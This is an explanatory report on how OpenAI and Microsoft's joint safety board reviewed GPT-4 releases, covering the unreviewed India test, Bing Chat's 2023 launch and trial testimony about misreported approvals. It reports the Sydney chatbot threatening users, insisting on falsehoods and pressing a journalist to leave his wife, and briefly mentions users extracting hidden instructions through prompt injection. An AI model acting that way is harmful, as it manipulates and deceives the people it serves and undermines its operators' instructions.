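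OpenAI's directors also learned of the test late. Their board, which ran the nonprofit that governed OpenAI, was separate from the joint safety board and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says the directors discovered that Altman had not told them about the India test. It lists this among the problems that preceded his dismissal in November 2023, but doesn't date the discovery. Even if the directors had known at once, they could not have ordered Microsoft to stop, only told OpenAI's management to press the matter or to refuse Microsoft whatever the contracts allowed.

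According to Madhyamam, the chatbot's users were the first members of the public to use GPT-4 and did not know it. They had no reason to treat a threatening reply as a fault in an experimental model, and no obvious place to report it except the general support forum.

### Microsoft's changing account

Microsoft first explained the Indian complaints in February 2023. According to Mollman, a spokeswoman said that Sydney was a former code name for a chat feature that used "earlier models", and that Microsoft had started to test it in India in late 2020. In the version of the statement it gave Digital Trends, Microsoft said that the tests had begun "more than a year ago" and did not name a country. Both versions are compatible with a test of GPT-4 in 2022, since a feature that began with earlier models could have moved to a newer one. But a reader would have concluded that the users in India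 had tried something older than the new Bing.

In 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Microsoft later confirmed that the test had used GPT-4.

| Date | Microsoft's account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tests in India began in late 2020 with "earlier models" | Mollman |
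| February 2023 | Sydney ran in several markets for a year without such complaints; Parakhin later said his team had missed some | Semafor |
| March 2023 | The public preview had run on an early GPT-4 for five weeks | Search Engine Roundtable |
| October 2023 | The joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4 | Microsoft |
| 2024 | The India tests used no OpenAI model | NZ Herald |
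| After the 2024 denial; date disputed | The India test used GPT-4 | Madhyamam |

Sources differ on when Microsoft reversed its denial. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article of April 2026, but its account is second-hand. Microsoft may have corrected itself much earlier, at any time after Shaw's statement in 2024.

The false denial may have been an honest mistake. In a company of Microsoft's size, a product team can try a new model on a small share of users without the press office knowing. If that is what happened, either Microsoft had no reliable record of which checkpoint it had shown to which users, or its spokesman did not check the record before issuing a categorical denial. A joint board needs this information, because it cannot review a release that one of the companies does not know it has made. Someone at Microsoft may instead have known the truth and chosen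 not to disclose it, though the public evidence does not show this.

### Campbell's testimony

Campbell testified on 7 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), and left in 2024 when the company dissolved it. According to NeuronFeed, she told the court that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model itself posed a great risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because companies would need reliable safety procedures once their models became more powerful.

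NeuronFeed's article is a second-hand summary. Two other reports of her evidence do not mention India, which suggests that it was a small part of what she said. Piedmont Exedra focuses on her view that OpenAI had become less interested in research and more interested in products. It also reports that, when asked about computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, she agreed that OpenAI needed it to develop commercial products but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

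Campbell had reasons to judge OpenAI harshly, since Musk's lawyers called her as a witness and her former team had lost its place in the company. But she thought that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Her admission that the India test carried little risk also makes her more credible, since a witness who wanted to damage Microsoft could have exaggerated the danger.

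Her argument about precedent depends on the prediction that a company that skips a review without penalty may do so again, under the same commercial pressure, with a more dangerous model. But a company that is careless with weak models might still be careful with strong ones. Later events give some support to each view. Microsoft says that it put several frontier models through the joint review by October 2023, so the India test did not end the practice. But if Kokotajlo is right that the board took no action after the test, the companies did nothing to discourage a second violation.

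Campbell also judged the risk with hindsight. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4 and its successors, and people knew roughly what it could do. In 2022 that was uncertain, and the review was meant to reduce the uncertainty before outsiders used the model. If Microsoft alone could decide that a model was too harmless to need a review, the jointly agreed thresholds would have no effect when the companies disagreed.

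### Finding faults with a small trial

The main argument in Microsoft's favour is that people discover many faults only by using a product. After the new Bing disturbed a New York Times columnist in February 2023, Scott said of such conversations, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab." The Decoder, otherwise critical of the launch, argued more broadly that large AI models can realise their benefits only if companies develop them together with society.

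The argument is strong for rare faults. Suppose a chatbot turns abusive in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that tests 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, while a trial with 50,000 conversations has a chance of over 99%. The company would expect about five abusive conversations in the trial, far fewer than if it launched the product to millions of people.

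But the company may not hear about a fault that its users encounter. Suppose one in 20 of the affected users complains, and half of the complaints reach someone who understands them. The chance that the company hears of the fault then drops to about 12%, hardly better than the small test team's chance. Microsoft ran the service, so it could have improved those odds by searching its logs for abusive replies without waiting for complaints.

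The trial in India revealed the fault, but Microsoft failed to act on it. Users described the fault on the company's own forum, the representative did not understand them, and the executive responsible later said that nobody had complained. The episode supports Scott's general point that real users find faults, but it undermines his use of that point to explain the problems of February 2023, because users had already found similar behaviour the previous November. In Semafor's view, Microsoft should have disclosed the Indian test and what it had learned from it, but did not need to take the chatbot down or suppress every strange reply.

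A trial is also a poor way to find the most serious risks. Users may complain when a chatbot insults them, but someone who gets its help with a cyberattack will keep quiet. Companies have to test the model for such capabilities themselves before release, and Microsoft's paper includes finding them in the joint board's work. By Campbell's account, the early GPT-4 posed no great danger of this kind, but a trial among ordinary Bing users could not have shown that.

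The argument for small trials is therefore compatible with asking for approval first. The board could have allowed the India test on conditions that would have made it more useful, such as a limit on the number of users, a notice that the chatbot was experimental, and a named person to read the complaints and stop the test if necessary. This would have taken Microsoft some time. If a full review took months, a lighter procedure for small trials would have been reasonable, provided both companies agreed which trials qualified.

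Microsoft opened the new Bing to the public in early February 2023. By then, the complaint about Sydney had been on its support forum for about eleven weeks.

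## The launch of Bing Chat in February 2023

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early that year, suggesting it "move slower on integrating its AI technology with Bing", according to a Wall Street Journal report that PYMNTS's *Microsoft and OpenAI Growing Tensions Center on Internal Competition* dates to 13 June 2023. The chatbot ran on an unreleased version of GPT-4, which OpenAI thought would give inaccurate or bizarre answers without more training. Microsoft launched it anyway, and users soon received both inaccurate and bizarre answers.

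Bing Chat's launch is the clearest reported case of an integrator shipping a model against its developer's advice, but the evidence that OpenAI gave this advice is thin. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* notes that the Wall Street Journal relied on unnamed sources. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing* repeat the Journal's account, so they don't confirm it independently. Ars Technica, in an article republished by Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), reported that it had asked both companies for comment and that OpenAI had not immediately responded. In the remarks it quoted, a Microsoft spokesperson defended the launch but neither confirmed nor denied the warning.

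The Journal's sources spoke roughly four months after the launch. By then the chatbot had failed, so anyone at OpenAI who'd had doubts would remember them more clearly and would have a reason to stress that the failure was Microsoft's. But the warning is plausible, because OpenAI was still working on GPT-4 when Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

OpenAI's Sam Altman nonetheless spoke at Microsoft's launch event on 7 February. He and Microsoft's Kevin Scott also gave Stratechery a joint interview, published in *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Altman would probably have stayed away if OpenAI had formally refused consent. Perhaps people at OpenAI advised Microsoft to wait and OpenAI's leaders accepted that the decision was Microsoft's.

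### ChatGPT and the pressure to launch

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice, according to TechYes's copy of a news article about the Journal's report. Some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the launch date, according to HKCERT's copy of the Ars Technica article, and some employees thought ChatGPT was stealing Bing's "thunder". Others argued that Microsoft could learn from how people used ChatGPT.

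Within about ten weeks, OpenAI and Microsoft each released a chatbot despite unease at the other company. Microsoft was uneasy about competition, while OpenAI reportedly objected to the quality of Bing's model. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in its advice, since delaying Bing would have kept ChatGPT's closest competitor off the market for longer. Microsoft could have discounted the warning for that reason, even if the people who gave it were sincere.

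Microsoft wanted to take search traffic from Google. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on Google's likely response: "I want people to know that we made them dance." Engadget reports that Bing's traffic rose by 15% early on and that people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. Microsoft might have made the same gains by launching a month later, unless Google had launched first.

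On 7 February Microsoft opened the new Bing as a limited preview. Stratechery reported the next day that Microsoft would not name the model and said only that it was more advanced than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. People who tried the preview therefore could not have known that the developer had not finished preparing the model for release.

### The conversations and the limits

On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, reports that the chatbot told Roose it was in love with him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Roose admitted he had tried to push it out of its comfort zone, but said the conversation left him "deeply unsettled". Other users got into arguments with the chatbot or received false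 answers. Some used prompt injection (entering text designed to override a system's instructions) to extract information that Microsoft wanted to keep secret.

Microsoft published an explanation the following night, which GeekWire quotes. The trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft said it happened because long sessions could confuse the model and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone, as TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* also reports.

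Both causes follow from how such a chatbot works. To write each reply, the model processes the earlier conversation again, along with Microsoft's standing instructions. If the user writes an emotional message and the model replies emotionally, both become part of that text and make the next reply more likely to be emotional too. The standing instructions also make up a smaller share of the text with every exchange. Starting a new session removes the accumulated conversation.

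Scott told Roose that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations. Two days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations contained 50 or more messages.

Users objected on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and Microsoft began relaxing the limits within days. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) describes an increase that Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, announced on 24 February. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reports another, which he confirmed on 4 March. Digital Trends (2023) covered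 a further increase on 8 March.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 | Windows Central |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |

The per-session limit dealt with the fault. Even after the increase of 8 March, it was below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. A daily limit does much less, because a user with 50 turns can hold ten five-turn conversations, each starting afresh.

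In early March Microsoft also added a counter that showed users how many turns they had left, and let them choose between more precise and more creative answers. Fortune (2023) reported that by 16 March Microsoft was opening the chatbot to far more people. On 4 May, Microsoft (2023) announced that Bing's chat would soon carry out simple tasks in its Edge browser, such as finding a film and playing it. The problems of February changed the product but delayed Microsoft's plans very little.

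### Why the safeguards missed long conversations

In its October 2023 paper for the UK government, Microsoft lists five steps it took to manage Bing Chat's risks, besides testing before launch. It released the product in stages, linked to sources, filtered the output, gave the model standing instructions (a "metaprompt") and limited the number of exchanges per session. The list does not give dates, so it doesn't show that Microsoft introduced the limit on exchanges ten days after the launch, in response to the failures.

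The other four were poorly suited to the problem. Links to sources help users check claims about the world, but they cannot help users check a chatbot's declaration of love. A filter can stop a slur or instructions for violence, but a message urging a man to leave his wife may contain nothing the filter recognises. The conversation with Roose was disturbing largely because the chatbot persisted, and a filter that checks each message separately would not detect that persistence. The standing instructions applied to the whole conversation, but they competed with a growing amount of other text.

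Releasing Bing Chat in stages limited how many users its faults affected and gave Microsoft time to fix them before more people joined. It could not prevent the faults, and the preview was large enough to include journalists whose articles reached millions of readers.

The testers should have had the best chance of finding the problem, but Microsoft's paper does not report how long their conversations were. In its first-week post, Microsoft acknowledged that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". A tester who thinks of the product as a search engine will ask a few questions and stop. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions may also succeed or give up within a few turns. If most tests went like that, even careful testers could have seen few conversations long enough to cause the problem.

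### OpenAI's work on GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, five weeks after Microsoft opened the preview. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the preview had used "an early version" of GPT-4, GeekWire reported. *Confirmed*, another copy of the announcement, by Microsoft vice president Mehdi, describes Bing's model as "customized for search" but gives no details of the customisation and does not identify which company did it.

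OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and OpenAI's response to them, sets out the timetable:

| Date | OpenAI's work on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | The model finishes its initial training; OpenAI starts to recruit outside experts to test it |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | More than 50 experts contribute; OpenAI tests and retrains successive versions |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI staff attack the launch version to find its weaknesses |
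| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases the model |

OpenAI says that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released the model. Microsoft opened its preview roughly six months after the initial training ended, so going by dates alone, it skipped only the last few weeks of this work. But Microsoft first had to build a product around the model, and the checkpoint it used in February could have been weeks or months old. OpenAI also spread its six months of work over a series of versions. It ran adversarial tests on the launch version only four days before release, although it had already tested several similar versions.

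The system card compares two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early had learned to follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, while GPT-4-launch had been through OpenAI's further training before release. Microsoft's phrase "an early version" doesn't necessarily refer to GPT-4-early, since there were other checkpoints between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds details of the training method, citing competition and safety, so outsiders cannot work out what Bing's version lacked.

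In the further training, people wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-4 learned to imitate them. People also ranked the model's answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. GPT-4 then learned to produce answers that scored well. For some prompts, another copy of GPT-4 graded each answer against written rules, such as whether it refused a dangerous request in the right way.

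This work helps explain why OpenAI might have asked for more time. OpenAI reports that its measures against invented facts raised accuracy from around 30% in an earlier version to around 60% on questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. GPT-4-launch also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest more training could have made Bing noticeably more accurate.

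The evidence is weaker for the bizarre answers. The system card's main categories of risk include invented facts, harmful content, privacy and cyberattacks, but not a chatbot that becomes hostile or infatuated over a long conversation. Its section on harmful content mentions harassing and demeaning text, which covers part of the problem. Its published automatic tests mostly measure how the model responds to prompts chosen to elicit prohibited or sensitive material. GPT-4-launch might have behaved better than Sydney, but the system card does not show that OpenAI had tested for behavior like Sydney's.

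The GPT-4 Technical Report thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". Companies thank their partners as a courtesy, so this is little evidence against OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft. But the acknowledgement shows that OpenAI was unwilling to criticise the launch in public five weeks later.

### Nadella's defence

In a Wired interview published the same day as the Journal's report and quoted by Ars Technica, Nadella said that Microsoft had not launched Sydney on the first day he saw it with GPT-4, because the company first had to build "a safety harness." But he said the company also knew it could not do all the alignment (making a model behave as intended) in a laboratory, adding, "You have to align it in the world and not in some simulation."

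OpenAI's own practice gives him some support. In its release announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI credits lessons from ChatGPT as well as from attacks by testers. For example, according to the system card, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4 to make fewer such mistakes. OpenAI could collect these answers only because it had released ChatGPT while it still made such mistakes.

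For Bing, the argument works better for some faults than for others:

| Fault | Reported before the launch | What the preview added |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and threats | Users in India, from November 2022 | Microsoft linked the problem to long sessions |
| False claims that the chatbot defends | Users in India; OpenAI's reported warning about inaccuracy | Particular weak spots, such as live sports scores |
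| Declarations of love | Only OpenAI's reported warning about "bizarre" answers | The behaviour itself |
| Long conversations for entertainment | No known report | Microsoft learned that many people wanted them |

The earlier complaints were detailed. The Decoder recounts that when a user in India cited a tweet by Elon Musk about his purchase of Twitter, the chatbot insisted the tweet was a hoax. Another person, who said he had used the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January, quoted it as saying, "You are wrong, and I am right." Microsoft would have learned from these reports that the chatbot could defend a falsehood and become hostile toward the person who corrected it.

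Public use showed what people wanted from the chatbot. Employees can guess that users will try to befriend a search engine, but they cannot tell how many will or for how long. Public use also showed where Bing needed fresher information. TechSpot reports that Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much supporting data to improve factual answers, such as figures from financial reports.

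Scott's claim that lab testing could not have revealed such conversations goes too far, because testers can choose how long a conversation lasts. If one in 20 long conversations goes badly wrong, a team that deliberately holds 100 of them has more than a 99% chance of seeing the problem. If the team holds 100 ordinary conversations, and only 1% of them are long, the chance is about 5%. Testers might not have predicted that the chatbot would profess love to a journalist, but they could have discovered that its behaviour deteriorated in longer conversations.

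Microsoft could have learned from public use while limiting conversations to five turns, then raised the limit as the evidence came in, as it did after 17 February. The limit required no new training and would have made little difference to most users. A company that expects public use to reveal faults has a particular reason to start with tight limits, because it doesn't yet know what the faults are.

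Microsoft may have believed OpenAI's prediction and launched because it found the risk acceptable. Press accounts of the preview describe false answers and disturbed users, but no serious injuries, so OpenAI could have been right about the bizarre answers and still wrong about the release. Microsoft could reasonably have thought that what it would learn justified a few thousand strange conversations. But the users had not agreed to help finish the model, and Microsoft had not told them which model it was.

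### What OpenAI could have done

OpenAI would have had few good options for stopping the launch. According to TechYes, Microsoft licensed OpenAI's models for Bing, Azure, Office, Windows and many other products. By February, Microsoft already had a version of GPT-4 working in Bing. Public accounts of the licence published in 2023 do not show whether Microsoft needed OpenAI's approval for each product, and if it did not, OpenAI could only give advice.

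The joint safety board was the obvious place for OpenAI to object, but no public record shows whether the board reviewed this checkpoint before the preview. Even if the contract gave OpenAI grounds to sue, a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the delay OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI did control the later checkpoints, but withholding them to punish Microsoft would have left Bing's users with the worse model. Promising a better checkpoint by a fixed date would have been more useful, because Microsoft could then have weighed the delay against a definite improvement. The reports do not mention whether OpenAI made such an offer. A warning that the model needs "more training", with no date attached, is hard for an integrator to plan around and may sound like a request for an indefinite delay.

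OpenAI could also have made its doubts public. Even saying that the preview used an unfinished version of GPT-4 would have helped users judge its answers. But this disclosure would also have revealed an unreleased product, embarrassed OpenAI's main investor and perhaps breached a duty of confidentiality. Altman instead took part in the launch, which lent it OpenAI's reputation.

Microsoft had been in a similar position over ChatGPT. Engadget described it as having influence over OpenAI without full control, and its executives' misgivings did not stop that launch either. In practice, the company that owned each product decided when to release it.

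### Image input, July 2023

The two companies' next staggered release went more smoothly. GPT-4 could process images as well as text. The technical report of March 2023 demonstrated this by having the model explain why photographs of a bulky old monitor connector plugged into a phone were funny. But the system card excluded image input from its scope, so OpenAI announced the ability without publishing an assessment of its risks.

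Microsoft announced in July 2023 that Bing Chat users could upload a picture and ask about it. Microsoft blurred any faces. OpenAI announced the feature for ChatGPT's paying users in late September. Microsoft had again put one of GPT-4's abilities into a widely used product before OpenAI did, but there is no known report that OpenAI objected. The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that OpenAI agreed, since the alleged dispute over the India test stayed out of the press for more than a year.

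The blurring gives one reason the companies could have agreed. The system card had warned that GPT-4, combined with outside data, could help someone try to identify a private individual. A clear photograph of a stranger's face would make that easier. Microsoft could reduce the risk in Bing by blurring the face, without retraining the model or waiting for OpenAI to decide how ChatGPT should respond to such pictures. The blurring also blocked harmless requests, such as a blind user asking whether the people in a family photograph were smiling.

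## Disputes inside OpenAI over which releases the board had approved

People at OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft not to rush Bing Chat, yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the launch. A developer's managers may want a release as early as the partner does, while its safety staff or directors would rather wait. A joint review then helps the directors only if someone tells them accurately what the reviewers decided. According to a journalist's book and sworn testimony from 2026, Altman twice misinformed colleagues about the joint OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board. The first dispute was over approvals for features of GPT-4, and the second was over whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval at all. Altman denies that he is dishonest.

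### Three enhancements to GPT-4

The first story comes from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, whose newspaper published material from her book *The Optimist* in 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University AI policy expert who had been a director since 2021 (Fortune, 2024), asked for the documentation and found that the joint board had approved only one of the three, according to TBPN Digest.

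"Winter 2022" probably means the end of that year, because OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training only in August. The model was then still months from its public release. None of these summaries claims that OpenAI released an enhancement without approval, so the complaint is about what the directors could know. The summaries also don't name the enhancements, so it is hard to judge how much the missing approvals mattered. For example, a new writing style would have needed less scrutiny than the ability to act on a user's behalf.

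thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter post that is highly critical of Altman, gives the same numbers. But it relies on Hagey too, so the agreement adds nothing. Hagey drew on insiders, and the directors who later dismissed Altman had a reason to remember the episode in a way that justified their decision. On the other hand, Toner's claim is easier to check than most recollections of a meeting, since the joint board either had or had not recorded three approvals.

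Altman may have made an honest mistake. Suppose the joint board had approved one enhancement and told staff it expected to approve the other two after more testing. A chief executive in a hurry might then have reported all three as approved. The directors would still have been misinformed, because they would not have known that the other two needed more testing.

TBPN Digest reports that Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, felt they lacked the technical depth to assess the models' risks. It adds that the directors spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to appoint, while Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeatedly blocked candidates. Toner and McCauley were therefore poorly placed to judge GPT-4 themselves, and the joint board's approval substituted for the expertise the directors lacked. Toner didn't need to understand the model to check whether an approval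 existed, but she did need to think to ask.

McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her doubts covered much more than safety approvals.

Microsoft's representatives on the joint board presumably knew which enhancements they had approved. If so, a false report from Altman would have misled OpenAI's own directors but not Microsoft. The joint board could have prevented this by sending the directors a copy of each decision. OpenAI's current safety committee, which Altman left in 2024, can request that the company delay a release. Its chair would not tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever had to halt one.

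### The review of GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 as a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could accept much longer inputs. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, described a dispute over the model's review in a video deposition that the court heard on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think the model had to go through the joint board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Murati said she then had the model reviewed. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, which cites Gizmodo, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

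Dupré reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati knew first-hand what each man had told her but could only infer what Altman believed. Kwon might have given Altman a qualified answer that Altman mistook for clearance. This is less likely if Hagey's account is right, because in thezvi's summary of it, the company's head lawyer denies ever saying such a thing.

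The two accounts are not fully independent. According to thezvi, the GPT-4 Turbo episode was one of dozens of examples that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, collected before Altman's dismissal, and screenshots from Murati's Slack channel supported most of them. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which may give her a reason to criticise Altman. But she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

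According to Piedmont Exedra, Elon Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had paid to testify about nonprofit governance. He asked Schizer to assume that these things had happened, so the exchange was not evidence that they had. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

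Journalists' summaries of Hagey's account also conflict. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* reports that Altman gave the directors incorrect information during the GPT-4 Turbo launch, whereas thezvi writes that he gave it to Murati.

| Account | Who received the false statement | Did the joint board review the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Murati, under oath | Murati | Yes, because she insisted |
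| thezvi, retelling Hagey | Murati | Apparently not |
| The Decoder, retelling Hagey | OpenAI's directors | Not stated |
| Molo, in a question to Schizer | "Others" | No |

Murati's testimony is the best evidence on both points. She was preparing the launch, spoke under oath, and described something she had arranged herself, but she also had an interest in showing that she had done her job properly. Molo's version and hers could both be partly right if OpenAI opened the model to some customers before the review was complete, though no report describes this happening. The joint board's records would settle the matter, but neither company has published them.

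If Murati is right, the model was reviewed before its release, so Schizer's answer about an unreviewed release doesn't apply to it. The false statement would still matter, because the review happened thanks to a senior executive who doubted her chief executive and could ask the general counsel directly. A product manager who was told that the lawyers had cleared a launch would probably have gone ahead without a review.

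### What counts as a new release

Someone at OpenAI could honestly have thought that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, because it was a version of GPT-4, which the joint board had already reviewed. Although thezvi is critical of Altman, it calls the decision not to go through the board "not crazy" and objects only to a lie about the lawyers' opinion.

There was also a good argument for a review. Bing Chat had become hostile and strange mainly in long sessions, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted much longer inputs than GPT-4. A board that had examined GPT-4 with shorter texts could not assume that the new version would remain stable with longer ones, even if the name "GPT-4" covered both models.

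Microsoft's published description of the joint board does not resolve such cases. It ties reviews to capability thresholds that remain secret. It also does not explain how much a model must change to count as a different model, or whether a product can change enough to need a second review when its model stays the same.

Reviewing every release with changed weights would be a clear rule, but it would quickly overwhelm the reviewers. If a developer ships 30 updates a year and each review takes two weeks, the reviews need 60 weeks of work. The rule would also not cover dangerous changes that leave the weights alone, such as letting a chatbot send emails or run code.

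A rule based on capability would let small updates through, but the companies would have to choose what to compare each update with. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test when the board reviews it, and the rule requires another review after a gain of ten points. The developer then releases five updates that each add four points. If it compares each update with the one before, no update triggers a review, although the model ends up scoring 70. If it compares each update with the last version the board reviewed, the third update triggers a review because the model then scores 62.

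Even the second comparison depends on the test measuring the right thing. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a copy of live coverage from the trial. She also said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the tests are unreliable, a low score is a poor reason to skip the review that might show where they fail. The company that wants to launch the model may also run the tests.

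When a developer offers fine-tuning, each customer creates a new version of the model, possibly with weaker safeguards, yet the developer can truthfully say that its own model has not changed. The joint board could not review thousands of these versions separately. It would have to treat offering fine-tuning as a release in itself, test how easily customers could remove the safeguards, and decide what data they may use.

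New audiences matter as well. ChatGPT made a language model available to anyone with a web browser, and OpenAI's directors complained about how they learned of it. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that they "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reports. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but thezvi, drawing on Hagey, also says Altman did not tell the directors in advance. The complaint was about what the directors knew of the launch, and it does not show whether the joint safety board had reviewed ChatGPT.

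Either company can exploit a vague rule without openly defying the board:

| The change | How a company could argue that it needs no new review |
|---|---|
| An updated model | The developer calls it a version of a model the board has approved |
| Fine-tuning access | The developer says customers, not the developer, create the new versions |
| A new consumer product | The integrator says the board has already approved the underlying model |
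| A trial in one country | The integrator says a small test is not a release |

Each argument will sometimes be right, but the company making it usually wants the release, and the other company may not hear of the decision in time to object. So it also matters who interprets the rule. A legal department can advise on whether an agreement requires a review, but a lawyer's opinion that it doesn't is not evidence that the model is ready.

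OpenAI and Microsoft could have reduced the problem by requiring a brief notice before every change to a model's weights, inputs, tools or audience. Each company would have a few days to ask for a full review, and the reviewers could quickly dismiss trivial changes. Because the two companies competed, either could use such requests to delay the other's product. A review deadline would limit this abuse, but it would also rush the reviewers when a change turned out to be more dangerous than it first appeared.

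### Musk v. Altman

The testimony about these reviews became public through a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024 over a different issue. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

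Musk's lawyers used the safety reviews to argue that OpenAI had neglected its mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how they also used testimony from Murati, Toner and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility. Toner said the directors had dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that this pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to the directors' oversight. The missing approvals were therefore part of the directors' case against him, but Toner's testimony does not show that they were decisive. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and told the court he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

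Altman disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo asked him about statements by former employees, including Murati, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The reports of his testimony do not include a specific answer about GPT-4 Turbo or the three enhancements.

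After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI, which is a reason to treat his lawyers' claims with caution. It is a weaker reason to doubt Murati, since the reports don't mention her having any stake in xAI's success.

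On 18 May, the nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the claim against Microsoft failed on the same ground and that an antitrust part of the case remained unresolved. Musk said he would appeal.

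The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misreported approvals, whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review or whether it received one. The finding that Musk sued too late did not concern these events, since they happened in 2022 and 2023, no more than about two years before he sued. Even if Musk had won, the questions might have remained open, because the jury could have found that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity for money without considering how OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed their models.

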